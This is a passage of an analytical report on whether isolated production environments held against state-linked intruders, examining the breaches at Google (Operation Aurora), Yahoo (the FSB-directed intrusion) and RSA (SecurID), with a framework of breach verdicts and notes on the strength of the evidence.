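# Whether isolated production environments held against state intruders in technology-firm breaches

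## What an isolated production environment is and how a breach tests it

A technology firm's production environment is the set of systems that run its live service or make its product. Firms separate it, to varying degrees, from the corporate network, which is the set of internet-connected systems staff use for email, documents, chat and web browsing. Staff will eventually open something malicious. The separation is meant to limit the damage to a laptop and some correspondence, and to protect the keys and code that customers depend on.

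Hackers working for governments have repeatedly tested isolated production environments since at least 2009, when intruders from China broke into Google. The results now also interest AI developers, because one plan for protecting model weights is to isolate them in the same way. The weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

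### One engineer's day

Microsoft keeps email, video calls and web research out of its production environment because attackers can use them to take over accounts. Engineers who run its online services use these tools on the corporate network instead. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) lists the dangers, which include spear phishing (a message written to trick one particular person) and malware that steals login tokens.

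An engineer who has to fix a fault in production can use the same laptop as for office work. An undated Microsoft document on how the company protects its administrators describes a locked-down laptop with two virtual machines, which are computers that software simulates inside a physical one. The engineer uses one for email, documents and browsing and the other for administrative work. The underlying machine runs only software that Microsoft has signed or approved. To enter production, the engineer signs in with a second account, separate from the corporate one, and confirms the login with a hardware token. The second account has no mailbox, so attackers can't send it phishing emails.

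According to Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview*, engineers who have signed in still have no privileged access to production by default. They must request a particular privilege through a tool called Lockbox, which rejects any request outside the engineer's role. A reviewer decides on the rest. An approved privilege expires after a set period, which Microsoft says is normally four to eight hours, and the engineer must then make a new request to regain access. The session runs through gateways that the company monitors. A thief with the engineer's smartcard and PIN would still need a reviewer to approve a request.

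The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, gives other organisations much the same advice. It recommends separate accounts for administrative tasks, dedicated workstations and "jump boxes", intermediate machines through which administrators connect. Strictness varies, even within one company's publications. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* tells customers to give people in the most sensitive roles a separate workstation for email and browsing, and admits that this is inconvenient. According to the account above, Microsoft's own administrators use one laptop for administrative work as well as email and browsing.

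### The systems worth protecting

A key store holds the secret cryptographic keys that a firm uses to sign, encrypt or authenticate. When someone logs in to an online mail service, the service issues a token, a small piece of data signed with a secret key, and the mail system then gives access to whoever presents that token. Signing keys are especially dangerous to lose because anyone with a copy can make valid tokens for every account the key covers. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents, calls signing keys "the cryptographic equivalent of crown jewels". The owner may not notice the theft, because copying a key leaves the original in place.

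A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that uses a key but is designed never to release it. NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines it as a physical device that safeguards and manages keys and provides cryptographic processing. A server sends the module something to sign, and the module sends back the signature. This prevents an intruder from copying the key, but an intruder who controls the server can still send requests until the firm removes them. The Cyber Safety Review Board accepted that traditional HSMs may not be workable at some scales, and held that the important idea was isolated storage that releases keys as little as possible. Even very large firms have been late to use HSMs for some keys. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company announced in September 2024 that it had moved the token-signing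 keys for its consumer and business accounts into HSMs, together with virtualisation-based protection in Windows.

A source repository stores a firm's program code and its history. Programmers read from and write to it all day, which makes it awkward to put behind the same boundary as a key store. Microsoft wrote that it had begun looking for a different security approach for developers because they need more flexibility than administrators. An intruder sometimes needs only a working login to copy the code. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a suspected Chinese espionage campaign against American organisations, which Google's incident responders investigated. In several cases the intruders used legitimate credentials to log in to the web page of an internal code store and downloaded repositories as ZIP archives.

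A build system turns source code into the software that a firm ships. An intruder there can add a few lines of code that appear in no repository but reach every customer who installs the software, possibly under the firm's own signature. Protecting the system means controlling who can change the build and what it pulls in from outside. Microsoft reported that, as of November 2025, nearly all its production build pipelines and 94% of its release pipelines followed centrally governed templates. It put network isolation that blocks direct access to public code libraries at about 89% complete.

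An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. People use the term loosely, and those who write security rules have argued over it. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022), a message to a mailing list on network-security standards, replies to two draft definitions. Under both, data could cross the gap only by hand, and one specified that this takes a person and a transfer device, such as a USB stick. Josefowitz wanted a stricter definition, under which nobody could overcome the gap without physical manipulation that leaves physical evidence, such as a cable where no cable should be. By that test, a machine whose wireless link is only switched off in software has no air gap.

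### Degrees of separation

Firms combine several arrangements that lie between an open network and an air gap. In the lightest, a firewall or router between two parts of a network passes only the traffic that its access list allows. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing network segmentation and segregation* (2025) lists this method alongside virtual local area networks, which divide one set of switches into several logical networks, and virtual machines, which keep activities apart on shared hardware.

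These methods depend on the security of the systems that administer them. In at least two of the intrusions that Yoder and colleagues describe, the intruder took control of the server that manages a firm's virtual machines and used it to clone machines of the kind that hold login directories and password vaults. An intruder can read files from such a clone without switching it on, so the security software installed on it never runs.

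Separate identity systems add another kind of barrier. Microsoft recalls that its staff often used the same username and password for development, test and production, and that nobody worried about this while network boundaries were strict. With shared credentials, a password stolen from an office laptop also works in production, and the firewall cannot distinguish the thief from the employee. If production has separate accounts in a separate directory, the office password does not work there. Microsoft went further and gave administrators a different identity for each service, so that one stolen account exposes only one service.

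Physically separate networks with a single guarded way in are stronger still, as are data diodes, devices that let data flow in only one direction. An air gap is the strongest form of isolation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) treats virtual networks and access lists as measures for cases where physical separation is not achievable, which suggests that the agency ranks them below it.

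A technology firm can seldom isolate its production environment completely, because administrators need access to it, updates have to come in, and software and data have to go out to customers. Microsoft explains that its online service teams manage everything by remote access, because they work far from the data centres and the data-centre staff have no login to the systems. Some web browsers, for example, release a new version every week, and each one needs review and repackaging before it can go onto an administrator's machine.

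Debugging can also involve moving data out of the production environment. When a program crashes, engineers want to examine a snapshot of its memory, and the tools for that may be on the corporate network. Microsoft now forbids staff to take such snapshots out of its most sensitive signing environment, but at one time it did not. Other links only let staff view production systems. A Microsoft product team writes that its members' normal accounts have some read access to its cloud-hosted systems, and that they can get administrative rights only for a limited time and with a second person's approval.

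Each of these is a permitted connection, meaning a link or credential that the firm allows across the boundary so that people can do their work. Operators of power plants and factories face the same problem. *Maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, joint guidance from several national cyber agencies, describes isolation from the internet as the traditional state of industrial networks. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), assumes that connections exist. Its principles include limiting the exposure of those connections, logging all of them and having a plan for isolation. It is therefore useful to know which connections the owner of an "isolated" system left open and who can use them.

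### Five verdicts on a breach

A breach tests isolation when an intruder gets inside a firm that keeps something valuable behind a boundary. The outcomes fall under five verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held | The intruder was in the corporate network and did not get into the protected environment. | A hacker reads the finance team's email for a month; complete production logs show no session that staff cannot account for. |
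| Crossed | The intruder got into the protected environment. | A hacker takes over an administrator's session and copies a customer database from a live server. |
| Outside the boundary | The intruder took the asset from a place that the isolation did not cover. | An engineer once emailed a key to a colleague, and the hacker finds it in the mailbox. |
| Used in place | The protected key or system stayed put, but the intruder made it do what they wanted. | A hacker submits a malicious program to an HSM, which signs it. |
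| Undetermined | The public record does not show how the firm lost the asset. | A secret key turns up in an attack after the firm has deleted the logs from the year of the theft. |

Each asset gets its own verdict, so one breach can produce several. If an intruder copies code from a repository on the corporate network and never enters production, the code was outside the boundary and production held. If an intruder breaks into production and operates a hardware security module (HSM) there, the intruder has crossed the boundary and also used the module's key without extracting it.

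An isolated production environment may hold because an intruder tries to get in and fails, or because the intruder finds everything they came for in the company's email and never tries. A failed attempt is much better evidence of a strong boundary than a month in which the intruder only read email.

### What counts as evidence

Government reviews are the best source, where they exist. The Cyber Safety Review Board interviewed 20 organisations for its review of the Microsoft intrusion, including victims and rival cloud providers, and its published conclusions were critical of Microsoft. But much of its account of events inside the company rests on what Microsoft told it. Indictments are a little less reliable. Prosecutors accuse named people of specific acts, but defendants who work for a foreign state seldom stand trial, so courts rarely test the details. Forensic reports by outside investigators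 draw on disks and logs, but the victim usually pays for them and decides how much to release.

Company statements are the most common of these sources and the weakest. The firm knows more about the breach than anyone else, but it also has customers to reassure. In September 2023, Microsoft published a probable explanation for how it had lost a signing key. It realised soon afterwards that it had no evidence for a central step, but left the text uncorrected for more than six months, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. A firm's admission that it lost a key is more credible than its claim that production was untouched, because it has little reason to invent a loss that would worry customers.

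Leaked intelligence documents are hard to place in this ranking. The intruders wrote them for their own colleagues and superiors, so they had no motive to hide a success and some motive to exaggerate one. Usually only a fragment becomes public.

Firms often report that they found "no evidence" of access to a protected system. That can mean that investigators checked full records and saw nothing wrong, or that they had hardly any records to check. Showing that no access occurred is much harder. The firm needs a log of every connection to the system during the whole intrusion, stored where the intruder could not alter it, and must be able to trace each connection to someone with a reason to make it. Microsoft, for example, found no evidence of a breach in the perimeter of its signing system, yet the key had got out, and the company had no logs to show how or when.

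Logs usually fail because firms delete them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of a year's investigations by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, gives 90 days as the standard retention period and 122 days as the median stay of espionage intruders. A firm with 90 days of logs would have lost the first month of such a stay by the time it discovered the breach. The intruders Yoder and colleagues tracked stayed for 393 days on average, so the same logs would cover less than a quarter of that time. In many of those cases, the traces of the original break-in were gone. The intruders had also removed their malware from some machines, and investigators could find it only in old backup images.

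A firm that keeps logs only briefly can thus truthfully report "no evidence of access", but it cannot show that no access occurred. That statement alone only weakly supports a verdict of held. If the intruder is later found to have the asset and nothing shows how they got it, the verdict is undetermined. The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted cloud providers to keep logs of access to a signing key for as long as the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. Microsoft has since adopted a two-year retention period for its central security logs, but most of the breaches in this report happened before that.

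### Which breaches are included

The cases run from Google in 2009 to F5, a maker of networking products, in 2025. The others are Yahoo, the security firm RSA, the SIM-card maker Gemalto, the certificate issuer DigiNotar, the software firms SolarWinds, 3CX and TeamViewer, Microsoft (more than once), the network provider Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency service Safe{Wallet}. Each involves a technology firm, an intruder with reported links to a state, and some public evidence of how close the intruder came to production systems, key stores, build systems or source repositories. The link to a state is firmer in some cases than in others. Cases count regardless of the intruder's motive, so hackers who steal money for North Korea are included.

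Ordinary criminal breaches are a poor test of an isolated production environment. Kutscher contrasts criminal groups, which in 2025 sought immediate impact, with espionage groups, which sought persistence. The median stay was 14 days across all of Mandiant's cases and 122 days for espionage. A gang that encrypts the office file servers and demands a ransom may never look for the signing keys, so we can't infer from its failure to take them that the boundary would have stopped it.

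Public cases are a biased sample. Governments rarely review an intrusion that isolation stopped, and a theft that nobody has noticed leaves no public record. Counting the cases in which isolation held therefore cannot give its success rate. The cases are more useful as a record of the routes intruders took.

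## Google and Yahoo: source code, login systems and user databases

Foreign hackers broke into two large email providers, Google in 2009 and Yahoo in 2014. In each case the hackers wanted to read the mail of particular people, such as Chinese human rights activists or Russian journalists. They targeted the login systems because those control access to every mailbox.

After a user enters a password, a mail service stores a small file called a cookie in the browser, which lets the user back in for a while without the password. A hacker with a forged cookie can open the mailbox the same way. To forge one, the hacker needs to know how the service builds its cookies, which the source code shows, and the secret values that go into them. Alternatively, a hacker who controls the right machine inside the firm can have it produce the cookie.

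### What Google stated

Google first described the breach publicly in *A new approach to China* (2010), a blog post of 12 January by David Drummond, the company's chief legal officer. In mid-December Google had detected a "highly sophisticated and targeted attack on our corporate infrastructure" from China, and the attackers had stolen intellectual property. They had also attacked at least twenty other large companies, in fields from finance to chemicals. The campaign became known as Operation Aurora.

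Google had evidence that a main aim of the attackers was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and it believed they had failed. They appeared to have reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and account information, such as the date the user opened the account, but not the text of any message. Google also found that outsiders had routinely been getting into the Gmail accounts of dozens of human rights advocates in the US, China and Europe. It blamed phishing or malware on the users' computers, so those intrusions do not test Google's defences.

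Google said the attack was on its corporate systems. But the attackers saw email subject lines, which are part of the live mail service, and Google did not explain how. It also did not say what intellectual property the attackers stole.

### The reported route to the login code

Three months later, Markoff (2010) gave a much fuller account in the New York Times report *Cyberattack on Google Said to Hit Password System*. He relied on one anonymous source with direct knowledge of the investigation.

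According to this person, a Google employee in China clicked a link in an instant message. The link led to a malicious website, which gave the intruders access to the employee's computer. From there they got into the computers of a group of software developers at Google's headquarters in California, and then gained control of a source repository the developers used.

The repository held the code of Gaia, the program that let users and employees sign in once, with one password, to almost all of Google's web services. The raid took less than two days. Google had described Gaia in public only once, at a technical conference four years earlier, yet the intruders seemed to know its developers by name and tried to access their work computers first. They had access to Moma, an internal directory that described each employee's work, and may have found the names there. They copied the code to servers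 at Rackspace, a Texas hosting company, and investigators did not know where it went next.

This route did not cross a guarded boundary between an office network and a separate one. A computer in the China office could apparently reach developers' machines in California, and those machines could reach the code because the developers worked on it. The repository had some protection, since Markoff writes that the intruders needed sophisticated techniques to get into it, though he does not describe the techniques.

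Google's executives declined to comment on the new details, so in 2010 everything specific about Gaia came from a single anonymous source. CBS News' *Cyberattack Targeted Google Password System* also relied on that person's account to the Times.

The intruders did not appear to have taken any Gmail passwords, but outside experts told Markoff that the code could show skilled attackers weaknesses that Google's own engineers had missed. The experts also considered whether the intruders had meant to add a back door to Gaia. Google would then have installed the altered code in dozens of its own data centres, which would have given the intruders access to production systems without a break-in there. The experts thought this would have been remarkably difficult, especially once Google knew about the theft, and Markoff reports no sign that it happened.

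### Why so many staff could reach the code

Other Aurora victims besides Google lost code this way. McAfee, a security company that analysed malware from the attacks, concluded that the intruders had targeted source code at several large firms. Two McAfee executives presented this conclusion at a security conference in March 2010, according to CRN's *RSA*, a trade-press report from the event.

McAfee also examined Perforce, the repository software that Google used, and found that it sent passwords across the network unencrypted and let anonymous users create accounts. The software also ran with more privileges than it needed, which gave a hacker who broke into it another way to attack the machine it ran on. The trade magazine CIO reported these findings and a more general complaint from George Kurtz, McAfee's chief technology officer, that most companies had little security around their source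 code and kept few logs of access to it.

These weaknesses are easier to understand on a server that only colleagues can reach. Letting new team members open accounts without asking anyone saves time. The main protection is then the edge of the corporate network, and at Google the intruders were already inside that network.

The flaws McAfee found in the software do not explain how the intruders got into Google's repository, and CIO pointed out that they had little to do with the actual attacks. Perforce (2010), which makes the software, replied to McAfee that hackers seeking a company's intellectual property would naturally look where the company stores it.

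In spring 2025 the Australian researcher Morgan Robertson found 6,122 Perforce servers exposed to the internet, SecurityWeek reported. On 72% of them, an account that the software had enabled by default still let anyone read source code without logging in. On 21%, at least one account had no password and let visitors change the code as well. Firms that leave a repository facing the internet are probably more careless than most, so these figures can't be applied to the internal repositories of a company like Google.

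### What the group was looking for

More than a decade after Aurora, Google gave evidence about the group behind it to the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was reviewing the 2023 Microsoft intrusion. Google's analysts had linked at least one entity tied to the Microsoft intruder to that group. Citing its meeting with Google, the Board reported that the group tried to find out where the source code for account logins was, which engineers worked on it, how organisations put their login systems into production, and where and how they managed the cryptographic keys for login cookies.

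An intruder with all of this information would know whose computer to attack, how the service builds its cookies, how new code reaches the live servers and where to look for the keys. Only the code and the engineers' names are likely to be easy to find on a corporate network. The keys should be behind a stronger boundary, and the group's interest in deployment suggests that it was looking for a way to cross it.

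The testimony makes Markoff's account much more credible. His anonymous source had described a search for the developers of the login program by name, and Google attributed the same interest to the same group. But the Board wrote about "organizations" in general. It did not specify what the group had looked for inside Google in 2009 or report whether the group ever found the keys.

### How far the Aurora intruders got

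The repository holding Google's login source code was outside any production isolation, judging by the intruders' reported route, which ran entirely through employees' computers. Google's admission that it lost intellectual property is strong evidence of a theft. The evidence that the stolen property was Gaia, the login system, is moderate and consists of Markoff's source and later testimony about the group's aims.

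The isolation of the cookie keys seems to have held, but the evidence is fairly weak. The intruders wanted the activists' mail, and with the keys and the Gaia code they could probably have forged cookies and read it. Google reported that they saw only the subject lines and account details of two accounts, but it made that count within a month of detecting the attack and published no logs. If the raid on Gaia took less than two days, the intruders may also have run out of time before trying the key store.

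It is unclear how the intruders obtained data from the two Gmail accounts. They may have used an internal tool that gave staff a limited view of user accounts, which would be consistent with their seeing subject lines but no messages. Or they may have reached a live server. Google did not describe what separated its offices from its data centres in 2009, so its statement is not enough to choose between these explanations.

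### Google's redesign

Google announced in January 2010 that it had already used what it learned to improve its infrastructure. Markoff reported that the company had tightened security at its data centres and on the links between its services and users' computers. The Board, again drawing on its meeting with Google, later described a much deeper redesign of the identity system and presented it as a response to Aurora.

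Google's main change was to move login tokens, as far as possible, from *stateless* to *stateful*. A server checks only the signature on a stateless token, so anyone who steals the signing key can forge one. With stateful tokens, Google records a unique identifier in a database when it issues each token and can look up that identifier when someone presents the token. A forged token with a valid signature fails because Google has no record of issuing it.

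According to the Board, the check does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider for their logins. It would also fail if an intruder could write false entries into the database or get the genuine system to issue a token. Google still has some stateless tokens, and it shortened how long they are valid.

Google also automated the replacement of signing keys where it could. Automation helps because people postpone manual replacements that might interrupt the service. A stolen key stops being useful once the firm retires it, so frequent replacement leaves a thief less time to find and use one. The Board gives monthly replacement as an example of a suitable interval for cloud providers generally.

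The remaining changes address the kind of route that Markoff described. Google introduced what the industry calls Zero Trust networks, which check the user and the device wherever they are and give a request no extra trust for coming from inside the office. It also adopted two-factor login with FIDO-standard hardware devices, which makes it much harder to get into an account with a phished password. Under these rules, an intruder who controlled one computer in China would no longer get close to the developers in California simply because their machines shared a corporate network. The rules offer less protection if the intruder controls a developer's own computer and waits for the developer to log in.

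Google assumed that intruders would get inside its corporate network, rather than relying on stronger perimeter defenses to keep them out. For the tokens, it planned for the loss of a key. The Board did not report when Google completed each change or how it tested them, so the redesign is better evidence of what Google thought had gone wrong than of how well the new system resists a state intruder.

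### The intrusion at Yahoo

Yahoo was also a victim of Aurora, according to the Board, which cites a list from the Council on Foreign Relations. The intrusion of 2014 to 2016 came from a different country and is far better documented. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2017 indictment, *United States of America v. Dmitry Dokuchaev*, accuses Dmitry Dokuchaev and Igor Sushchin, two officers of Russia's security service, the FSB, of directing it. Alexsey Belan, a criminal hacker whom American prosecutors had already charged over intrusions at three other companies, carried out the break-in.

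The other main source is Yahoo's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to US regulators for 2016, which includes the findings of a board committee. Yahoo's admissions are credible because it had good reason to play the thefts down. It was selling its business to Verizon, which cut the price by $350 million in an amendment that also dealt with the breaches. The prosecutors give many more details, but the three men they charged over Yahoo's network lived in Russia, where the US could not bring them to trial.

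The group got into Yahoo's network early in 2014, partly with stolen employee credentials, and the intrusion lasted until at least September 2016. Belan searched the network and found the User Database, which held information about every account, and the Account Management Tool, which let Yahoo view and edit that information. In late October 2014 he planted malicious code to secure his future access to Yahoo's servers.

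### The copied backup

In November and December 2014, Belan copied at least part of a backup of the User Database as it stood in early November. He used the File Transfer Protocol, a common method for sending files, to move some of it to a computer he controlled.

Yahoo said the breach affected about 500 million accounts. The data included names, telephone numbers, dates of birth, and security questions and answers, some of them unencrypted. It also included hashed passwords, which Yahoo had scrambled in a way that is hard to reverse. Yahoo said the affected system did not contain payment card or bank details.

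The item most useful to the FSB was the *nonce* stored for every account, a cryptographic value that Yahoo used to create that account's login cookies. The U.S. Department of Justice said in its public summary of the case that the database contained information needed to forge cookies for more than 500 million accounts. A backup of the user database therefore also contained some of the secrets used to create login cookies, and whoever protected the backup may not have thought of it that way.

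Yahoo's security team understood by December 2014 that the attacker had taken backup files, but the company did not disclose the theft until September 2016. The committee found that the legal team had enough information in 2014 to justify a serious inquiry and did not pursue one, though it did not conclude that anyone had deliberately suppressed the facts.

Yahoo also reported a separate theft dating from August 2013, which it first estimated had affected more than one billion accounts. Yahoo could not identify the intrusion behind that theft and did not attribute it to a state, so this report gives no verdict on it.

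### The account management tool

The intruders used the Account Management Tool, Yahoo's software for running the service, as staff would, and did not need a flaw in it to take over an account. On 9 October 2014 they opened the record of a metals company's chief executive and changed the recovery address, which Yahoo used to help users regain access, to one that Dokuchaev controlled. About five minutes later Dokuchaev clicked the confirmation link that Yahoo had automatically sent there, and then he changed the password.

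The tool could not search the text of the database, so the intruders could look someone up only if they already knew the account. But they could search the stolen backup for recovery addresses at a particular company, which gave them a list of Yahoo accounts that probably belonged to its employees. They then looked up those accounts in the tool.

Senior executives and legal staff knew in late 2014 that a state-sponsored intruder was exploiting the tool. Yahoo notified 26 users, consulted law enforcement and added security measures, but according to the prosecutors, the group was looking up accounts in the tool again in January and February 2016. Belan had also loaded a program onto Yahoo's network to erase traces from its logs, which made the intruders harder to track.

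### Cookies without passwords

The group forged login cookies inside Yahoo's network, using programs they had loaded onto the company's computers, and outside it, using the nonces from the stolen backup. Yahoo's servers treated an intruder with a forged cookie as already logged in and required no username or password.

Yahoo changed an account's nonce whenever the user changed their password, and this provides unusually good evidence that the forgery took place outside Yahoo's network. The prosecutors compared the dates of password changes with the group's attempts to get in. The attempts failed on accounts whose owners had changed their password after the theft, but succeeded on the others, even if the owner had set a new password just before the theft. That is the pattern to expect if the intruders were working from the November 2014 copy. It also shows the value of replacing secrets, which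 Yahoo did only when a user changed their password.

Prosecutors write that the group needed the nonce "among other information" but do not list the rest. Yahoo believed that an intruder had read its proprietary code to learn how to forge certain cookies. According to the indictment, the cookie-making source code was stolen in August 2015, but Dokuchaev had already forged a cookie in December 2014. The group must have had some earlier method, perhaps its programs on Yahoo's own machines. It is not public whether the group also needed a company-wide secret key or, if so, how it got one.

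Prosecutors say the group used forged cookies to open the contents of more than 6,500 accounts. Between March and July 2015, Belan also forged cookies for more than 30 million accounts to collect their owners' contacts for a spam scheme. He used a script on Yahoo's network that could make tens of thousands of cookies at a time. Yahoo's outside experts counted about 32 million accounts for which intruders had used or taken forged cookies in 2015 and 2016. Yahoo connected only some of this activity to the state-sponsored group.

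A record of issued tokens, like Google's, would have exposed the cookies that the group made outside Yahoo's network, because Yahoo would have had no entry for them. It might have missed cookies made inside the network if Belan's script called the same routine that Yahoo used for real logins.

### What separated Yahoo's systems

Several of these systems were part of production. The Account Management Tool changed live accounts, and the forged cookies worked on live mail servers. In the clearest case, which was unrelated to espionage, Belan altered servers of Yahoo's English-language search engine in November 2014 so that people searching for erectile dysfunction drugs saw a link that earned him commission. Access to mailboxes or shared folders alone would not have let him do this.

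Neither Yahoo nor the prosecutors describe any barrier between these systems and the corporate network. In one charge, prosecutors accuse the group of scanning Yahoo's corporate network "from a Yahoo server" in September 2014 and stealing information about the network's layout. This suggests that the server was outside the corporate network but connected to it. The alleged movement was also from a server towards the corporate network, whereas isolation mainly guards against movement in the other direction.

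| Yahoo asset | Verdict | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backup of the User Database | Outside the boundary | Strong for the theft, since Yahoo and prosecutors agree. Weak for the location: two charges mention access to the corporate network together with the theft. |
| Account Management Tool | Used in place | Strong. Yahoo's own committee confirmed the misuse. |
| Cookie-making source code | Undetermined | Moderate for the theft. No public account of where Yahoo kept the code. |
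| Systems that made login cookies | Used in place | Fairly strong. Prosecutors date individual scripts, and Yahoo's experts found forged cookies on a similar scale. |
| Live search servers | Crossed | Moderate. The charge is specific, but it comes from prosecutors alone. |

The intruders were certainly in Yahoo's production environment, but there is no evidence that they had much to get past. "Crossed" therefore needs qualifying, because it implies a boundary that someone tried to defend. Yahoo's losses are weak evidence against isolation itself, but stronger evidence that staff tools and backups can give an intruder much of what a protected database contains.

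The same FSB officers used a different method to go after mail held by Google. In February 2016 the group used Yahoo's tool to look up the account of an official at the International Monetary Fund. A week later they opened the account with a forged cookie and searched it for the Gmail address of a finance executive. Dokuchaev then turned to Karim Baratov, a hacker in Canada, to get into that Gmail account. Baratov sent phishing emails to individual users and charged about $100 for each successful break-in, and Dokuchaev gave him at least 50 Google accounts to attack this way. Prosecutors allege no intrusion into Google's own systems and mention no attempt at one, so the case does not show that Google's redesign kept the FSB out, but the group evidently had no supply of forged Google cookies.

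## RSA and Gemalto: secret keys on manufacturing networks

Google and Yahoo used their login secrets only on their own servers, so in principle they could have isolated them there. This was harder for RSA, an American security firm, and Gemalto, a French-Dutch maker of SIM cards. They sold small devices that each contained a secret key and worked only if the customer also had a copy of it. The firms therefore had to make huge numbers of keys, put them into devices and send copies to customers separately. Isolating the factory protects the keys there, but not in transit or after they reach the customer.

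Intruders sought both firms' keys in 2010 and 2011. At Gemalto, they were British and American intelligence agencies. Some of the agencies' internal documents later leaked, so outsiders can compare the intruders' account with the victim's, which is rarely possible.

### How a token and a server produce the same code

SecurID, RSA's main product, is a small token that employees use with a password to log in. It displays a six-digit code that changes every 60 seconds, as SDM's *RSA Hit By Hackers, SecurID Possibly at Risk* (2011) explained when the breach became public.

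The token and the login server can agree on a code without communicating because both do the same calculation. RSA puts a secret number, the seed, into each token, and the customer loads a copy of that seed onto its server. Both then compute

code = F(seed, current time)

where F is a fixed procedure that makes it impractical to work back from the codes to the seed. When an employee types in a code, the server runs F with its own copy of the seed and its own clock. If the results match, the employee presumably has the token.

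A thief with a copy of the seed can also run F without the token. The thief still has to find out whose token the seed belongs to and get that person's username and password or PIN. Phishing can supply those, and companies buy tokens to protect against stolen passwords.

### What left RSA in March 2011

The intruders got in with an infected Excel spreadsheet attached to an email that seemed to come from a recruitment partner. Sam Curry and David Castignola, two RSA executives at the time, described what happened next a decade later on the podcast Malicious Life. On the evening of Monday 14 March, an employee noticed a suspicious stream of data leaving RSA's servers and "shut down production", which cut off the transfer partway through. RSA traced the data that had left and found an encrypted package containing one of its own encrypted files, which held secret material for SecurID.

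RSA had a tool meant to stop encrypted data from leaving, but Castignola said the intruders had corrupted it. An alert employee was more effective than this automatic control.

RSA announced the breach on 17 March. Arthur Coviello, its executive chairman, wrote to customers that the intruders had extracted "certain information", some of it about SecurID. He was confident that this did not enable a successful direct attack on a customer, but said that it could weaken SecurID "as part of a broader attack". His description is consistent with stolen seeds, since a thief would still need usernames and passwords, but also with a much less serious theft.

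Customers could not tell which. *Breach of Trust* (Carr, 2011) examined five public statements that RSA made between March and June and listed three essential questions about them: what the intruders took, how much, and who was affected. In June, Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack* reported that RSA had still not detailed what the attackers had stolen.

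### Whether the thieves could read it

RSA had encrypted the stolen file, so the damage depended largely on whether the intruders also had its key. The company did not know in March. Curry said it reached a conclusion only in October 2011, after reconsidering a second attack.

That attack came in April, about five weeks after the first. It failed because RSA's systems were still shut down, "not because we were better at security at that point", Curry told Malicious Life. The company first assumed that the intruders had come back for the other half of the file. In October it found evidence that they had probably come for the decryption key. RSA concluded that they did not already have the key and so could not use the half they had stolen. Curry called the breach "probably a non-event". The company decided not to say so publicly, because customers had by then replaced what they needed to and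 more news might do more harm.

Curry was in a good position to know, but he did not describe the October evidence, and his inference has gaps. He also said two separate groups had been inside RSA. One might have had the key while the other was still looking for it.

The bigger difficulty is the attack on Lockheed Martin, the American defence contractor, a little over two months after RSA's announcement. In an open letter in June, quoted in ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011), Coviello said RSA had confirmed on 2 June that Lockheed's attackers had used what the March intruders stole. It is hard to see how a file that nobody could decrypt would have helped them. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 4 October, Coviello (2011) was more cautious than in June, but still acknowledged one case in which there were indications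 that the stolen information had played a part.

Perhaps the intruders took other, unencrypted information, such as records of which customer had which tokens. This is consistent with RSA's March letter, in which the company said that only some of the stolen information concerned SecurID. Or RSA may have been wrong about Lockheed in June, or about the key in October. The June statement deserves more weight than Curry's recollection, because RSA made it within days of the events and had strong commercial reasons to avoid such an admission.

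Press reports do not settle whether the cryptographic keys behind SecurID were compromised. SiliconANGLE's *RSA Blames “Nation State” and Tag-Team Hackers* (2011) reported that RSA had acknowledged the compromise of those keys, but Coviello's testimony a week earlier referred only to "certain information related to the RSA SecurID product".

### Replacing the tokens

Lockheed said it had detected and stopped the intruders before they reached any customer, program or employee data. A spokesperson told Dark Reading that the company then reset every user's password, added another layer of security to remote logins and mailed replacements for 45,000 SecurID tokens.

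After its own breach, Google automated the replacement of signing keys where it could. RSA and its customers could not do the same because each seed was inside a physical token that a user carried. RSA offered new tokens to customers "with concentrated user bases typically focused on protecting intellectual property and corporate networks" and paid for transaction monitoring. Infosecurity Magazine quoted the chief financial officer of EMC, RSA's parent company, as saying that the two measures had cost $66 million by July. Computerworld reported that EMC, in its quarterly filing, put the cost of the breach at $81.3 million and said that no further material losses were reasonably possible.

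RSA's offer to replace tokens is also some evidence that the thieves may have taken seeds. A new token comes with a new seed, so replacing tokens makes most sense if someone else might know the old seeds. But RSA presented the offer as a response to customers' lower tolerance of risk, and it might have made the offer just to keep those customers.

Rick Moy, the chief executive of the testing firm NSS Labs, criticised Lockheed for doing too little in the two months after RSA's warning. This seems harsh, given how little RSA had told its customers. The analyst Richard Stiennon complained to Dark Reading that RSA had disclosed too little, and thought the company had been counting on the theft not being a targeted attack.

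### Who did it

Coviello told reporters in October 2011 that RSA had identified two groups from their methods and was very confident that only a nation state could have been behind them. He did not name the state, but Curry later named China. Curry said that the first group, about eight people, kept hours almost exactly twelve hours apart from those of RSA's offices and took regular lunch breaks. RSA thought it had contained this group and had set a date to expel it when it discovered the second group, which was much more skilled and had hacked the first.

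Working hours alone are weak evidence, since an intruder can choose them to mislead. The target strengthens the case for a state, because an ordinary criminal would have had more obvious uses for a way past SecurID than attacking a maker of fighter aircraft.

### How far the RSA intruders got

RSA's letters, Coviello's testimony and the podcast interviews do not show how the company separated its seed store from the corporate network. Castignola's remark that an employee "shut down production" suggests the data came from or passed through production systems. But RSA also manufactured tokens, so Castignola may have meant the factory. The seeds could have been on an isolated network that the intruders broke into, or on an ordinary file server where someone had left a copy.

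The verdict for the SecurID file is undetermined because these sources do not show what the intruders had to get past. The theft is as certain as anything in this record, since RSA admitted it and paid the resulting costs.

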